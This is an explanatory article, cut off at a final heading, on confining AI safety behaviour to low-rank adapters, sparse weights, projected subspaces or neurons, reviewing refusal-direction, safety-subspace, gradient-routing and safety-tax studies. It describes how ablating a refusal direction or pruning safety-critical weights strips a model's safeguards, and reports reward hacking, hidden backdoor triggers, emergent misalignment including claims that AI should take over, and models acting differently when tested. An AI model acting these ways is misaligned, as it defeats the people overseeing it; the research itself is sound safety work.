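# Confining a Model's Values to Low-Rank and Sparse Parts of Its Parameters

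## What does it mean to keep a model's values in a small part of it?

A large language model predicts text by passing it through many layers of arithmetic. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine this arithmetic. Today's leading models have more than a trillion of them, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines. Developers set the weights during training, then keep them fixed while people use the model. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it turns an input into an output, so they differ from one prompt to the next.

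For each batch of examples, the training program calculates the gradient, which is how much the model's error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. It then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Developers first do this on an enormous body of general text. They then fine-tune the model by repeating the procedure on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and nothing in the procedure separates the weights that produce refusals from the weights that produce grammar.

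Several methods try to confine one alignment-relevant behaviour to a value component, a designated set of parameters or directions. This component may be a small matrix added beside the original weights, a few directions in the weights or activations, or a reserved group of neurons (the individual units of a layer).

### What the experiments measure

"Values" is a broader term than the experiments justify, because they measure only behaviours. They test whether a model refuses harmful requests, flatters its users, adopts a harmful persona, or engages in reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in a way the developers did not intend. Some of the strongest results on confinement are about knowledge of subjects such as virology, and they apply to values only by analogy.

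Researchers usually use refusal as a stand-in for values because it is easy to train and count. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained models on harmful requests paired with refusals. They then asked the models 310 policy-violating questions and had a second model judge whether the answers were safe. This score measures how often the answers were safe, but it doesn't explain why the models gave them.

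A refusal rate alone is an even poorer guide. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave nineteen models the same 141 prompts about protein design, in sets of three that kept the task constant and varied only the biological risk of the target. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Ranking the models by refusal rate gave a different order from ranking them by how well they told risky requests from benign ones. Grok 4.20 came seventh in the first ranking and top in the second. The rankings can differ because a model that refused everything would have the highest possible refusal rate without distinguishing between requests at all. Nine of the models hedged while helping with the riskiest requests, which a yes-or-no count of refusals does not record.

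A safe answer also doesn't have to be a refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that OpenAI changed GPT-5's safety training for this reason. Earlier training taught models to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. The newer method scores the answer itself for helpfulness and safety, and multiplies the two scores to get the reward. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details can score well, though a count of refusals would record it as compliance.

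Counting harmless answers instead also produces errors. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a judge model labels any answer without harmful assistance "non-harmful", even if the answer misunderstands the question. An audit of 200 such answers in Chinese and Hindi, from models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, classed only 40.0% as genuine refusals. Another 51.5% deflected on grounds of language or had no usable text. Larger models did much better. Some refusal measures exclude harm by design. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which studies the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, instructs its refusal judge to give a direct answer full marks however harmful it is.

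Refusing and recognising harm are also separate inside the network. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports one direction in the activations for harmfulness and a different one for refusal. Pushing the activations along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of whether the instruction is harmful. So if a component raises the refusal rate, we can't tell from the rate alone whether it changed what the model classes as harmful or only how readily the model declines.

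A model may also behave differently in a test than it does elsewhere. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) added one sentence to a scenario about starting a war, telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. This changed the judgments across a broad panel of deployed models. Asking a model about its values does not solve this problem, because its behaviour can differ from what it states. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) presents measures of the gap between the values a model states and those its dialogue expresses. A claim that some component holds a model's values is therefore a claim about scores on particular tests.

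### Few directions: the LoRA update

The commonest small component is a low-rank adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation to make fine-tuning cheaper, with no thought of safety. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers. Full fine-tuning replaces a matrix W with W + ΔW, where ΔW can be any grid of the same size. LoRA freezes W and restricts the change to the product of two thin matrices:

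W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the update can act. The constant α controls the update's strength, and Thinking Machines set it to 32. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged at first.

The simplest case is rank r = 1, where A is a single row, a, and B is a single column, b. For an input x, the adapter multiplies a by x to get one number, which measures how strongly the input points along a. It then adds b, scaled by that number, to the layer's output, so the change in the output always lies along b. A rank-16 adapter adds together the changes from sixteen such pairs.

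A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning can change each of them independently. A rank-1 adapter for the same matrix has 4,096 numbers in A and 4,096 in B, or 8,192 in total, which is one for every 2,048 original weights. A rank-16 adapter has 131,072 numbers, or one for every 128 original weights.

Adapters this small can store a lot. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets, but fell behind when a dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. They attribute this to how little information such training supplies. If each attempt yields one bit, then 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for a model of 8 billion parameters has 3 million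 parameters to store them in. The reinforcement learning tasks were mathematical, so the result shows that small adapters have enough capacity for a behaviour like refusal, but not that they can learn it.

However, models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning can score equally and still differ internally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, decomposed the weight matrices that the two methods produce into their component directions and found very different structures. An adapter is a different solution to the same task and should not be read as a compressed record of what full fine-tuning would have done.

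The chosen rank is also only an upper limit on how many directions an update uses. Stable rank measures how many it effectively uses. It is the sum of the squared strengths of all the directions, divided by the square of the greatest strength. An update with three directions of strengths 10, 1 and 1 has rank 3 but a stable rank of 102/100, or 1.02, because nearly all of its effect lies in one direction. According to *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, LoRA updates often have a much lower stable rank than their chosen rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that full fine-tuning for safety produced updates with much higher stable ranks, about 40 to 100 in most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. Yet they obtained comparable safety scores from a rank-1 adapter, so most of the directions that full fine-tuning used were apparently unnecessary for the score. This fits earlier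 evidence that a few directions govern refusal.

### Few weights: sparse changes

A change can also be small in that it alters few weights, in which case it is called sparse. A sparse change isn't necessarily low-rank, or vice versa. Adding 0.01 to every entry of the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix changes all 16,777,216 weights, but the update has rank 1. Adding 0.01 only to the diagonal entries changes 4,096 weights, about one in four thousand, but the update has the full rank of 4,096.

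In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, but the updates they examined for rank had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. They also repeated two of the reinforcement learning runs, training only the weights that had changed the first time, and got nearly the same models.

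The learned behaviour may not be confined to those few weights. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step. The updates look sparse because models compute with 16-bit numbers, and a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size is lost in rounding. Reinforcement learning uses such small steps that most changes fall below that threshold. An unchanged weight may therefore have received repeated updates too small to register. The weights that do change are also scattered through nearly every matrix in the network, and a fifth of several billion weights spread that widely would be very hard to inspect or remove.

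Reserved neurons are a tidier sparse component, because developers decide in advance which ones they are. They also differ less from adapters. A group of r neurons added beside a layer takes in the input through one thin matrix and returns its output through another, much like a rank-r adapter with a non-linear step in the middle. Developers can switch off either one without changing the original weights.

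### Projection

Projection confines an update to chosen directions or keeps it out of them. These directions and all their combinations form a subspace, and projection splits the update into the part inside the subspace and the part outside it.

Suppose a model has only two weights and fine-tuning would change them by (3, 4). Suppose also that changing the first weight damages refusals, so the first axis is a protected direction. The update is the sum of (3, 0), which lies along the protected direction, and (0, 4), which is perpendicular to it. The update's squared length is 9 + 16 = 25, and the protected direction accounts for 9/25, or 36%, of that. A method that shields refusals discards (3, 0) and applies (0, 4), while a method that confines new learning to the first axis applies only (3, 0).

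In a real model the important directions rarely coincide with single weights, but the arithmetic is the same. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors, the part of an update v inside the subspace they span is UUᵀv, and the part outside is v − UUᵀv. Choosing U is difficult because someone has to estimate from data which directions matter for refusal, and the projection won't remove an update along a direction that the estimate missed. The discarded 36% may also include something the developers wanted the model to learn.

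### Adding, shielding and collecting

Researchers put these tools to three uses, and success at one is weak evidence for the others.

One approach is to add a wanted behaviour through a small part of the model. For example, Xue and Mirzasoleiman take a model that already reasons well and train refusals into a rank-1 adapter. This succeeds if safety scores rise and the model still reasons well.

Another is to shield a behaviour the model already has from later training. Fine-tuning a safe model for an unrelated purpose often makes it less safe. Safe LoRA, a method by Hsu and colleagues, counters this by projecting the new adapter's update into a subspace derived from the difference between aligned and unaligned models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that methods that restrict updates in this way often fail when the later training teaches long reasoning, because learning it requires larger changes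 to the weights.

Developers can also confine an unwanted behaviour to one part of a model and then delete that part. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, mask the training updates so that chosen data change only a chosen region of the network. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply the idea to reward hacking by adding neurons to collect it and then deleting them. This requires more than adding a behaviour does, because an adapter that adds refusals only has to be enough to produce them, whereas the deleted part has to be the only source of the reward hacking.

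The hope is that people could inspect, swap or delete a value component, which they cannot do with behaviour spread through a trillion weights. Swapping is already routine for adapters. Hu and colleagues switch tasks by subtracting one adapter's BA and adding another's, and in their GPT-3 experiments an adapter took up about 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) apply the idea during pretraining, to knowledge rather than values. Their network has separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and an operator can run it with any combination of them switched on.

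Other parts of the network may also learn the behaviour, or relearn it after the part meant to hold it is deleted. Cloud and colleagues point to experiments by Lo and colleagues in which models very quickly relearned a concept that pruning had removed, perhaps because the right part is so hard to identify after training. Setting a part aside beforehand is not enough by itself. In one comparison, Ward and colleagues let every training attempt update all the added neurons, then deleted the reserved group as usual. The model still hacked its reward on roughly 22% of attempts.

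## Does safety behaviour occupy its own directions or neurons?

A developer who wants to shield or delete a value component must either find one in an existing model or build one. Finding one would take less work. If ordinary training already puts safety behaviour in a few directions or neurons of its own, the developer only has to locate them. Two findings from 2024 suggested that training does this, and several methods for protecting safety by projection depend on the idea.

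### The case for a small footprint

The best-known evidence concerns activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) concluded that one direction is both necessary and sufficient for a chat model's refusals. The models they studied refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction made the models refuse far less often and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless instructions too. A single direction is a very small part of the activation space, which has several thousand dimensions at each layer of such a model.

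In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the regions critical for safety in Llama2-chat models made up about 3% of the weights or, counted in directions, about 2.5% of the ranks. Removing these regions destroyed the models' safety but left them useful. Wei and colleagues suggested that this sparsity might explain why safety training is so easy to damage. The regions are small only in relative terms. In a model with 7 billion weights, 3% is 210 million, and 2.5% of the ranks of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is about 102 directions.

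A 2025 study extended the evidence from refusals to emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow harmful fine-tuning can cause. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on bad medical advice, using 336 adapters of rank 32. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 18.8% of the time, some sexist and some asserting that AI should take over. For each layer, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average activation over aligned answers from the average over misaligned ones. When they added one of these directions to a middle layer of the original chat model, up to 50% of its answers were misaligned.

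The direction also transferred between fine-tunes. The researchers extracted one from a medical fine-tune with only nine rank-1 adapters and removed it from a model with 336 adapters, fine-tuned on reckless advice about extreme sports. Misaligned answers fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. The two models had learned from different data through very different adapters, so whatever they shared probably came from the chat model both started from.

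The same experiments complicate the idea of a single misalignment direction, because two very different directions can produce the same misbehaviour. One is the averaged direction. The other is b, the output column of a rank-1 adapter that can cause emergent misalignment by itself. The two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only 0.04 (1 means that vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are perpendicular). Their effects partly converged in later layers, where the changes they caused had a cosine similarity of 0.42.

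### The case against a separate safety subspace

None of these results shows that the directions in question carry safety and little else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested that stronger claim on five open models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They first subtracted the weights of each base model, W₀, from those of its aligned version, W_A:

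Δ_A = W_A − W₀

They then applied singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the change each accounts for. The top k directions become the columns of U, and UUᵀ projects onto the candidate safety subspace. They varied k from 1% to 99% of the available directions.

Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so Δ_A reflects much more than safety. To isolate safety, Ponkshe and colleagues trained base models on only the safe answers in BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers labelled for harm. They then built more subspaces from the resulting weight changes.

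Next they fine-tuned the aligned and safety-tuned models on three kinds of data. The useful set had 20,000 mathematics problems, the harmful set had 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails, and the contaminated set was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. They measured utility as accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. To measure harmfulness, they had GPT-4o-mini rate the models' responses to harmful prompts from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

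The energy-kept ratio measures how much of a fine-tuning update Δ lies inside the subspace:

E(Δ) = ‖UUᵀΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Here ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The same calculation gave 9/25, or 36%, in the earlier example with two weights. If safety had its own subspace, harmful training should put more of its update there than mathematics training. Ponkshe and colleagues found no such difference. For both kinds of training, the ratio rose in proportion to the number of directions kept, and random subspaces of the same size captured just as much of the update.

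The top directions did affect behaviour more than random ones. The table gives the scores when Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of each update that lay in a quarter of the directions, either the top quarter or a random quarter from the same decomposition. The mathematics scores come from the useful fine-tune and the harmfulness scores from the harmful one.

| Model and score | Aligned model | Full update | Top quarter | Random quarter |
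|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, harmfulness | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |

In the smallest Qwen model, the top quarter of directions preserved 43% of the gain in mathematics and 46% of the rise in harmfulness. The random quarter preserved 21% and 20%. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update has most effect in the top directions, whether it teaches mathematics or harmful behaviour. In the two larger models in the table, the top directions clearly amplified harmfulness but hardly helped mathematics more than random ones did. This difference may be noise, because the mathematics gains were small to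 begin with, particularly in Qwen-2.5 7B, but the effects on mathematics and harmfulness match less closely than the paper's wording implies.

The contaminated fine-tune is closer to what a developer would face, because a few harmful examples can slip into useful data. It raised Llama 2 7B's mathematics score from 0.20 to 0.30 and its harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.08. Ponkshe and colleagues then tried to remove the harm by discarding the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. As they discarded more directions, utility and harmfulness fell together. Discarding the top alignment directions lowered the mathematics score more than discarding random ones did, and reduced harmfulness no faster.

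Safety might still have a subspace that the alignment update doesn't reveal. So Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates directly, with a measure they call Mode Subspace Overlap. For two updates V and W, they took the fewest top directions that account for a chosen share η of each update's squared size. If those directions number k_V and k_W and form the columns of Q_V and Q_W, then:

MSO(V, W; η) = ‖Q_VᵀQ_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W)

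The score is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Random subspaces of a d-dimensional space score max(k_V, k_W)/d on average, so any result has to be compared with that baseline. For example, if one plane contains the first and second axes of a space and another contains the first and third, they share one axis out of two and score 1/2. That is below the average of 2/3 for random planes in three dimensions, but far above the average of about 0.0005 in 4,096 dimensions.

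Harmful fine-tuning undoes alignment, so if safety had its own subspace, the harmful update and the alignment update should overlap strongly there. All the pairs of updates overlapped more than chance, but the strongest overlap was between the harmful and mathematics updates. The harmful and alignment updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model. For the safety-tuned models, the strongest overlap was between safety and mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the models' activations on 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets and one mathematics dataset. The activations for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics.

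Several checks support the negative result. It held when Ponkshe and colleagues safety-tuned a model with a different method, direct preference optimisation, and when they projected the update at only one layer at a time. Scores on a general knowledge test and refusals of harmless requests stayed steady across the projections, so the models had not become incoherent or started refusing everything.

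The test that best isolates safety provides the weakest evidence, however, because the safety-tuned models were not very safe. Safety tuning lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the aligned version scored 1.74. A subspace derived from such limited safety learning may reveal little about where safety behaviour is located in a well-trained model. The overlap between the harmful and mathematics updates may also be partly due to the experiment's design, since both started from the same aligned weights and used the same training settings.

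### Sufficient and exclusive directions

The positive and negative results are compatible because they concern different properties. A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if moving along it changes the behaviour. It is exclusive if it is sufficient, moving along it affects nothing else, and the model has no other way to produce the behaviour.

Suppose a network's activations consist of two numbers, a and b. The model refuses whenever 3a + b is more than 6, and its answers to algebra problems depend on 2a − b. At a = 1 and b = 1, the first sum is 4, so the model answers. Either raising a to 2 or raising b to 4 brings that sum to 7, so each direction is sufficient to cause refusal. Neither is exclusive to refusal, because the first change also moves 2a − b from 1 to 3 and the second moves it from 1 to −2, which disturbs the algebra.

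Experiments on refusal show much the same pattern. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven categories of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories covered harmful requests, and others covered requests that lacked essential information, asked for something the model couldn't do, or treated it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B the categories had clearly different directions, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 and some pairs close to perpendicular. Yet pushing the model strongly along any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect, making it refuse 92% to 100% of the requests it should have refused and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones.

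The choice of direction did change how the model refused. One direction led the model to stress that it wasn't human, while another produced terse expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues explain this using sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found a small core of features common to the different kinds of refusal, plus others specific to one or a few. On this account, the eleven directions are different mixtures of partly shared features.

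Joad and colleagues also found that refusal does not depend entirely on one direction. When they removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Safety refusals themselves also seem to involve more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, each containing infinitely many directions that can mediate refusal.

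Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering works. They describe it as local control, meaning that refusal in a given model is very sensitive to certain directions at particular layers. This doesn't show that those directions are used only for safety, or that they will still control safety behaviour after more training. For example, Wei and colleagues found sparse regions of weights that a trained model's safety depended on, but according to Ponkshe and colleagues, freezing those weights during fine-tuning was not enough to keep a model aligned. Further training could still undermine its safety by changing other weights.

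How much this matters depends on what a developer wants to do. Finding a direction that can produce a behaviour is enough to add that behaviour, but not to delete it. Filtering harm out of an update works only if the discarded directions carry little that is useful, and the contaminated fine-tunes did not meet this condition.

### Beyond linear subspaces found after training

Ponkshe and colleagues restrict their conclusion to linear subspaces, and their weight experiments test only some of these. Multiplying an update by UUᵀ keeps or discards whole output directions of a matrix, so no choice of U can select a scattered 3% of its individual weights. The experiments therefore do not rule out a sparse safety region like the one Wei and colleagues described.

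The test also doesn't cover nonlinear structure. Wollschläger and colleagues found that identifying truly distinct refusal mechanisms requires accounting for both linear and nonlinear effects. The two misalignment directions show why: they look unrelated when compared directly, at 0.04, and only their effects later in the network show what they have in common. A linear test could therefore miss a boundary between safety and other learning that a nonlinear test would find. This is only a possibility, and such a boundary would be little help to a method that relies on linear projection.

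The main limit of these experiments is that they all looked for safety behaviour after ordinary training. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping refusals separate from algebra, so it is not surprising that the two end up entangled. Gradient routing intervenes earlier, by choosing which weights can learn from which data, so the negative result doesn't show that it must fail. But the result does suggest that if the same directions are effective for many kinds of learning, gradient routing will have to counteract training's tendency to use them for safety too.

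### Does a neuron have one job?

Neurons are more convenient units than directions because researchers don't have to estimate them from data. But researchers long doubted that single neurons could be understood, since many appeared to be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders.

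Work from 2026 is more favourable to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, reported preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The audits treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how weak activations are counted and what qualifies as a single job.

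Two studies from November used more direct tests. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token (a piece of text) through a few of its many "expert" modules. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant function, though some were polysemantic, meaning they had several unrelated functions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

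A neuron can seem muddled because it responds to unrelated inputs, yet still have one consistent effect on the model's output. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel.

However, a neuron with only one job may share that job with many others, and a value component needs a job that only a few neurons do. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger model has more neurons. A computation can therefore be sparse as a percentage and still involve more neurons than anyone could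 inspect by hand, although these counts are for predicting text in general and refusal alone might need far fewer.

Shone and Dunlap found that single facts are spread out too. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. This result is about knowledge rather than values, but a model has to refuse requests about thousands of subjects, so it would be surprising if refusal depended on fewer neurons than one fact does.

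A neuron that detects only one thing can still contribute to several behaviours. For example, a neuron that detects only talk of explosives could help a model refuse to explain how to make a bomb and also help it answer a question about mining. Deleting the neuron might harm both abilities.

Changing neurons can be enough to change behaviour, just as changing directions can. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons chosen by what activates them and what they contribute steered models about as well as trained methods did. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website, reports an experiment that pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. The experiment used only that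 one question, and another model labelled the replies with no human check. Still, since thousands of neurons can each displace the model's usual identity, it is hard to regard any one of them as the place where that identity is stored.

Shone and Dunlap also compared fine-tuned models with their base versions, neuron by neuron. The models included some with emergent misalignment and some with hidden triggers for bad behaviour. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. An auditor may therefore be able to read the function of a neuron that changes during fine-tuning, and these neurons did help auditors find hidden behaviours. But the reuse makes deletion harder, because a neuron recruited for a bad behaviour may still perform its original function.

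## Can safety training be confined to a few weights?

A developer who only wants a model to refuse more often needs just a small change to the weights that leaves the model's other abilities alone, even if refusals share directions and neurons with other behaviour. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are a demanding test of whether such a change is possible, because ordinary safety training damages them badly.

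### What full safety training costs

Training a model to reason tends to weaken its refusals, so developers often add a stage of safety training afterwards. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found that this stage restored the refusals but lowered accuracy on reasoning benchmarks, a loss they named the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop, if any, in the model's reasoning performance after safety training.

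Safety training can greatly reduce a model's reasoning accuracy. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples from the DirectRefusal dataset. Each example pairs a harmful request with the short thought "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal. The model's average score on three safety tests rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, but its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5%.

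Some of this loss probably comes from the model refusing questions it could answer, which a benchmark marks as wrong. The same fine-tuned model refused about half of the XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also note that their fully fine-tuned models often refused programming questions unless the test supplied the first words of an answer.

### A rank-1 adapter for refusals

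Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute the safety tax to the high stable rank of the updates that full fine-tuning produces. They argue that refusal needs only a few update directions and that the rest disturb weights used for reasoning, so a low-rank adapter should avoid most of the damage.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on three models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1: two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion. They trained each model on DirectRefusal, either with full fine-tuning for five passes through the data or with a rank-1 adapter for ten. After each pass, they measured safety, as well as accuracy on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and two sets of programming problems, averaging over eight attempts per question.

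The adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to the original level. The 14-billion-parameter model lost a little accuracy on programming and the 8-billion-parameter model lost a little on mathematics, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly. The pattern was the same on a second safety test, which covered 14 categories of harm.

Further experiments on the 14-billion-parameter model tested how small the adapter could be. A rank-1 adapter gave the best trade-off between safety and reasoning in mathematics, and nearly the best in science. The adapter's location mattered more than its rank. Each layer of the network has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Adapting only the MLPs worked as well as adapting both parts. Within an MLP, an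 up-projection matrix computes a value for each neuron, a gate matrix scales those values, and a down-projection matrix turns them back into the layer's output. Adapting only the up-projection worked as well as adapting the whole MLP, and better on programming. Adapting only the gate or only the down-projection worked less well.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then adapted only 16 of the 48 layers. Adapting layers 17 to 32 worked as well as adapting all 48 in mathematics and science and slightly worse in programming, while adapting earlier or later blocks gave a clearly worse trade-off. Each up-projection matrix in this model has 13,824 rows and 5,120 columns, so rank-1 adapters on 16 of these matrices have 303,104 parameters in total, or about 0.002% of the model's weights.

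These experiments measure refusals of direct harmful requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman leave out jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request or pressure the model into answering it, because, they say, defending against them usually takes more than fine-tuning. Their benchmarks would also not detect a model refusing harmless questions because they sounded dangerous, unless those questions were about mathematics, science or code.

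Xie and colleagues instead attribute the tax to training data written by other models, which pulls the model away from its own way of reasoning. When they had s1.1-7B rewrite the DirectRefusal examples in its own words, full fine-tuning left reasoning accuracy at 48.7%, compared with 18.5% using the original examples, and the safety score was 96.3%. High-rank updates therefore can't be the whole cause. An ordinary rank-16 adapter trained on the original data preserved reasoning but left safety at its starting score of 38.3%. Their learning rate for adapters was a fifth of the one Xue and Mirzasoleiman used, which may be why safety didn't improve. With the rewritten data, the same adapter setup reached 98.7% safety and 59.2% reasoning accuracy, so low-rank adapters and rewritten data seem to work well together.

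### When extra rank does harm

Xue and Mirzasoleiman support their recipe with a mathematical analysis of a simple one-matrix model. The matrix starts out perfect at a base task, which stands for reasoning, and is then trained on a new task, which stands for refusal. The two tasks depend on perpendicular sets of input directions, but the inputs for the new task also contain a little noise in the other directions. The base-task weights turn this noise into errors. Full fine-tuning, if it runs long enough, removes those errors by setting the base-task weights to zero, so the matrix can no longer do the base task at all.

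An adapter of rank r can change only r directions, so it has to be large enough for the new task. Let C be the error of a model that always outputs zero, and let d_new be the stable rank of the new task. Then:

new-task error ≥ C(1 − r/d_new)

If refusal had a stable rank of 40, a rank-1 adapter would remove at most 1/40 of the error. The success of rank-1 adapters therefore fits the idea that refusal is a very low-rank task.

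Too much rank is also a problem. Suppose the new task needs only r_new directions. The adapter then uses the remaining r − r_new to erase the strongest directions of the base task, because that is the only way left to reduce errors from the noise. If d_base is the stable rank of the base task, then, apart from a term that becomes negligible as the noise shrinks:

base-task error ≤ C(r − r_new)/d_base

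For example, suppose refusal requires one direction and the developer chooses rank 4. The loss from the three surplus directions is at most 3% of C if the base task has a stable rank of 100, but could be half of C if the stable rank is 6. In simulations, no rank worked for both tasks when the base task's stable rank was 1.2. Only a narrow range of ranks worked when it was 15.5, and a wide range worked when it was 118.5.

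Xue and Mirzasoleiman conclude that adapters suit reasoning models because reasoning is complex and so probably high-rank, but they don't measure its rank. Their proof also assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular inputs, which fits poorly with the overlap Ponkshe and colleagues found between safety and mathematics updates.

The theory predicts that adapters will do worse when the ability being preserved is simpler. To test this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained refusals into Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model that follows instructions but doesn't produce long reasoning, and measured its usefulness on three language-understanding tasks. The adapter no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and usefulness. They suggest that following instructions has a lower rank than reasoning, so surplus directions destroy more of it. But this model was also much smaller than the other three and was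 tested on different benchmarks, so the experiment can't show that rank was the reason.

### Adapters as safety patches

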